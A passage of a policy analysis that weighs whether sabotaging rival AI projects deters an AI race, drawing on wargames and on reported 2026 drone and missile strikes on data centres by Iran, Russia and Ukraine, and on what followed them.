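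Supporters of sabotage can reasonably reply that even a year's delay is valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer or governments use it to negotiate. But a government that has just been bombed might instead put its best people to work on defeating the attacker.

The United States and China also differ in their ability and need to attack. MIRI's critique of the proposal treats mutual deterrence between them as the main case. The modeller considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible because China would have more targets to destroy, is less able to fight far from home, and would cut off some of its own chips by attacking the factories that supply American companies. The United States would also find an attack extremely difficult, but it has less need of one because it is ahead in the race.

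### Games about AI races

Role-playing games include the target's decision to continue or stop, which the model leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies that compete to build more capable systems. Its facilitators have described 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile, and cyber security mattered a great deal. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of a race between the United States and China.

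David Abecassis of MIRI has observed that in such games mutual sabotage slowed both sides but didn't stop either. If real governments behaved the same way, sabotage would delay a rival's project without winning a concession, as it did with Iran's nuclear programme.

The games are weak evidence for this, however. Facilitators or written rules set how many months a successful attack delays a project, so a finding that sabotage slows a project may only reflect what the designers assumed. The players' refusal to stop is more informative because they chose it themselves. But they had joined a game about a race, and giving up would have left them with little to do. The Intelligence Rising facilitators described recurring patterns in their 43 games but did not count how often sabotage made a rival halt.

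### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes damage to the buildings and their power supply, and water damage from firefighting. In September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored at two of the sites and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

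Iran was retaliating in a war, and the Council mentions no demand on Amazon or the Emirates. As a signal, the attack had a known sender but gave the victims no clear way to comply.

Iran's later threats were clearer. It named Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The warning was an attempt at deterrence with a clear condition, and Iran had already shown that it could carry out the threat. It is hard to judge whether the warning influenced Washington, because both governments had many other reasons to fight or hold back.

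The Emirates were reportedly reviewing the Stargate plan by September. This is the closest any of these wartime attacks came to changing a decision about a large AI project. But the review could lead to better protection or a different site rather than a smaller project. The Emirates were also not racing Iran to superintelligence, so they could reconsider the plan without giving up a lead over an enemy.

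The cost of insuring data centres in the Gulf has risen too. Attacks may therefore slow construction by frightening investors and customers, even if no government gives in. This supports the objection that the delay model overestimates how easily a target can keep building.

### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres

Russian forces began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September 2026, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). In *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, Antoniuk (2026) counts at least six damaged sites. A strike on 23 September cut fixed-line internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

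Russia's Defence Ministry said on 26 September that the centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!". The first statement presents the strikes as a way to weaken an army, which would be denial. The second looks more like an attempt to mock and punish civilians. Neither told Ukraine how to make the strikes stop.

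Ukraine responded in October with five strikes, three of which hit Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The dates in the table come from an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

| Date | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site disabled |
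| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to a site still under construction |
| 18 October | Data centre serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg | Damage not disclosed |

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three in four days. Email, payments, taxi bookings and navigation failed across Russia, and some arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. The facilities hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November most services were working again. Yandex had recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest. Full repairs could take up to six months.

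### Was Ukraine attacking Russian AI?

President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres as retaliation, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places them in a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's biggest businesses. The campaign had not previously included those businesses' data centres.

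The choice of targets suggests that AI may have been another reason for the attacks. Yandex's sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed its three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. A Russian state news agency had reported that the Balakovo centre would host the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, says the attacks appeared to be aimed at Russia's plans to match American and Chinese AI. Yandex and Sberbank are the country's two leading AI developers, so the attacks were not only on cloud services.

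The strikes did not hit a frontier project either. Sberbank estimates that the two companies are up to nine months behind the world leaders, while a university close to the Kremlin puts Russia three to five years behind. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

The effect on Russia could be much larger. Yandex's supercomputers use an Nvidia chip launched in 2020, and Western sanctions force Russian companies to buy such chips through expensive, indirect routes. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether its supercomputers were damaged. If Yandex did lose its chips, it would resemble a country in the delay model whose chip factories have also been destroyed. The same strikes would cause a much shorter delay for an American company that receives new chips every month.

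### Retaliation and adaptation

Ukraine's reply did not quickly stop the Russian attacks. On 10 October Russia's Defence Ministry reported another strike on a data centre in Kyiv, according to *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that on 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a centre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there.

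At least in the first two weeks, Ukraine's strikes on the same kind of target did not persuade Russia to leave Ukrainian data centres alone, though Russia might have attacked more often without them. Russia's attacks had not persuaded Ukraine to concede anything either, and had given it a reason to retaliate.

Both countries tried to make further attacks less damaging. Ukraine already kept important data on servers in allied European countries, and Datagroup had kept its services running from backup sites after an earlier strike. Russian law requires companies to store data at home, which left Yandex more exposed. After the attacks, Russian firms looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Yandex arranged for rival cloud companies to take on some of its customers, and the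 Russian government discussed military protection for data centres.

Vladimir Putin also took a small step towards pooling. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that on 2 November he ordered the owners of private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for the state. Открытые системы's *Частные ЦОДы обязали зарезервировать 10% мощностей для нужд государства* (2026) reports that the owners had ten days to comply, and would have to hand over the capacity at a capped price within a day of a government commission's decision. Putin wanted the reserve to keep information systems running, not for AI research. Still, the order makes it more believable that a government under attack would seize private computing capacity.

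### How far the wartime attacks apply to an AI race

Data centres proved as easy to damage as Hendrycks and his colleagues had argued, since even a drone with a fairly light explosive load can do lasting harm. But Iran was attacking neighbours across the Gulf, and Ukraine was attacking a country it borders. China would have to reach the American mainland, and the United States would have to get past Chinese air defences that nobody has tested in a comparable war.

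The attacks also illustrate a problem with the advice to build data centres away from cities. Data centres need so much electricity that developers may want them near power stations. The Balakovo site is close to a nuclear power plant that supplies it, so an attacker who intends a limited strike on the computers might cause a nuclear accident. No damage to the plant was reported, but The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) quotes the regional governor as saying that the drone attack on the city damaged homes and killed one person.

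Russia, a nuclear power, answered the attacks on its AI companies with further conventional strikes. This is some evidence that hitting such sites need not lead to nuclear retaliation. But Ukraine had been attacking Russian territory for years, and both countries were already bombing each other's refineries and power stations, so adding data centres as targets did not start a war or greatly widen one.

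A peacetime strike on an American or Chinese AI project would have no such background. The government under attack would lose some computers and would also have to decide whether a war with another nuclear power had begun.
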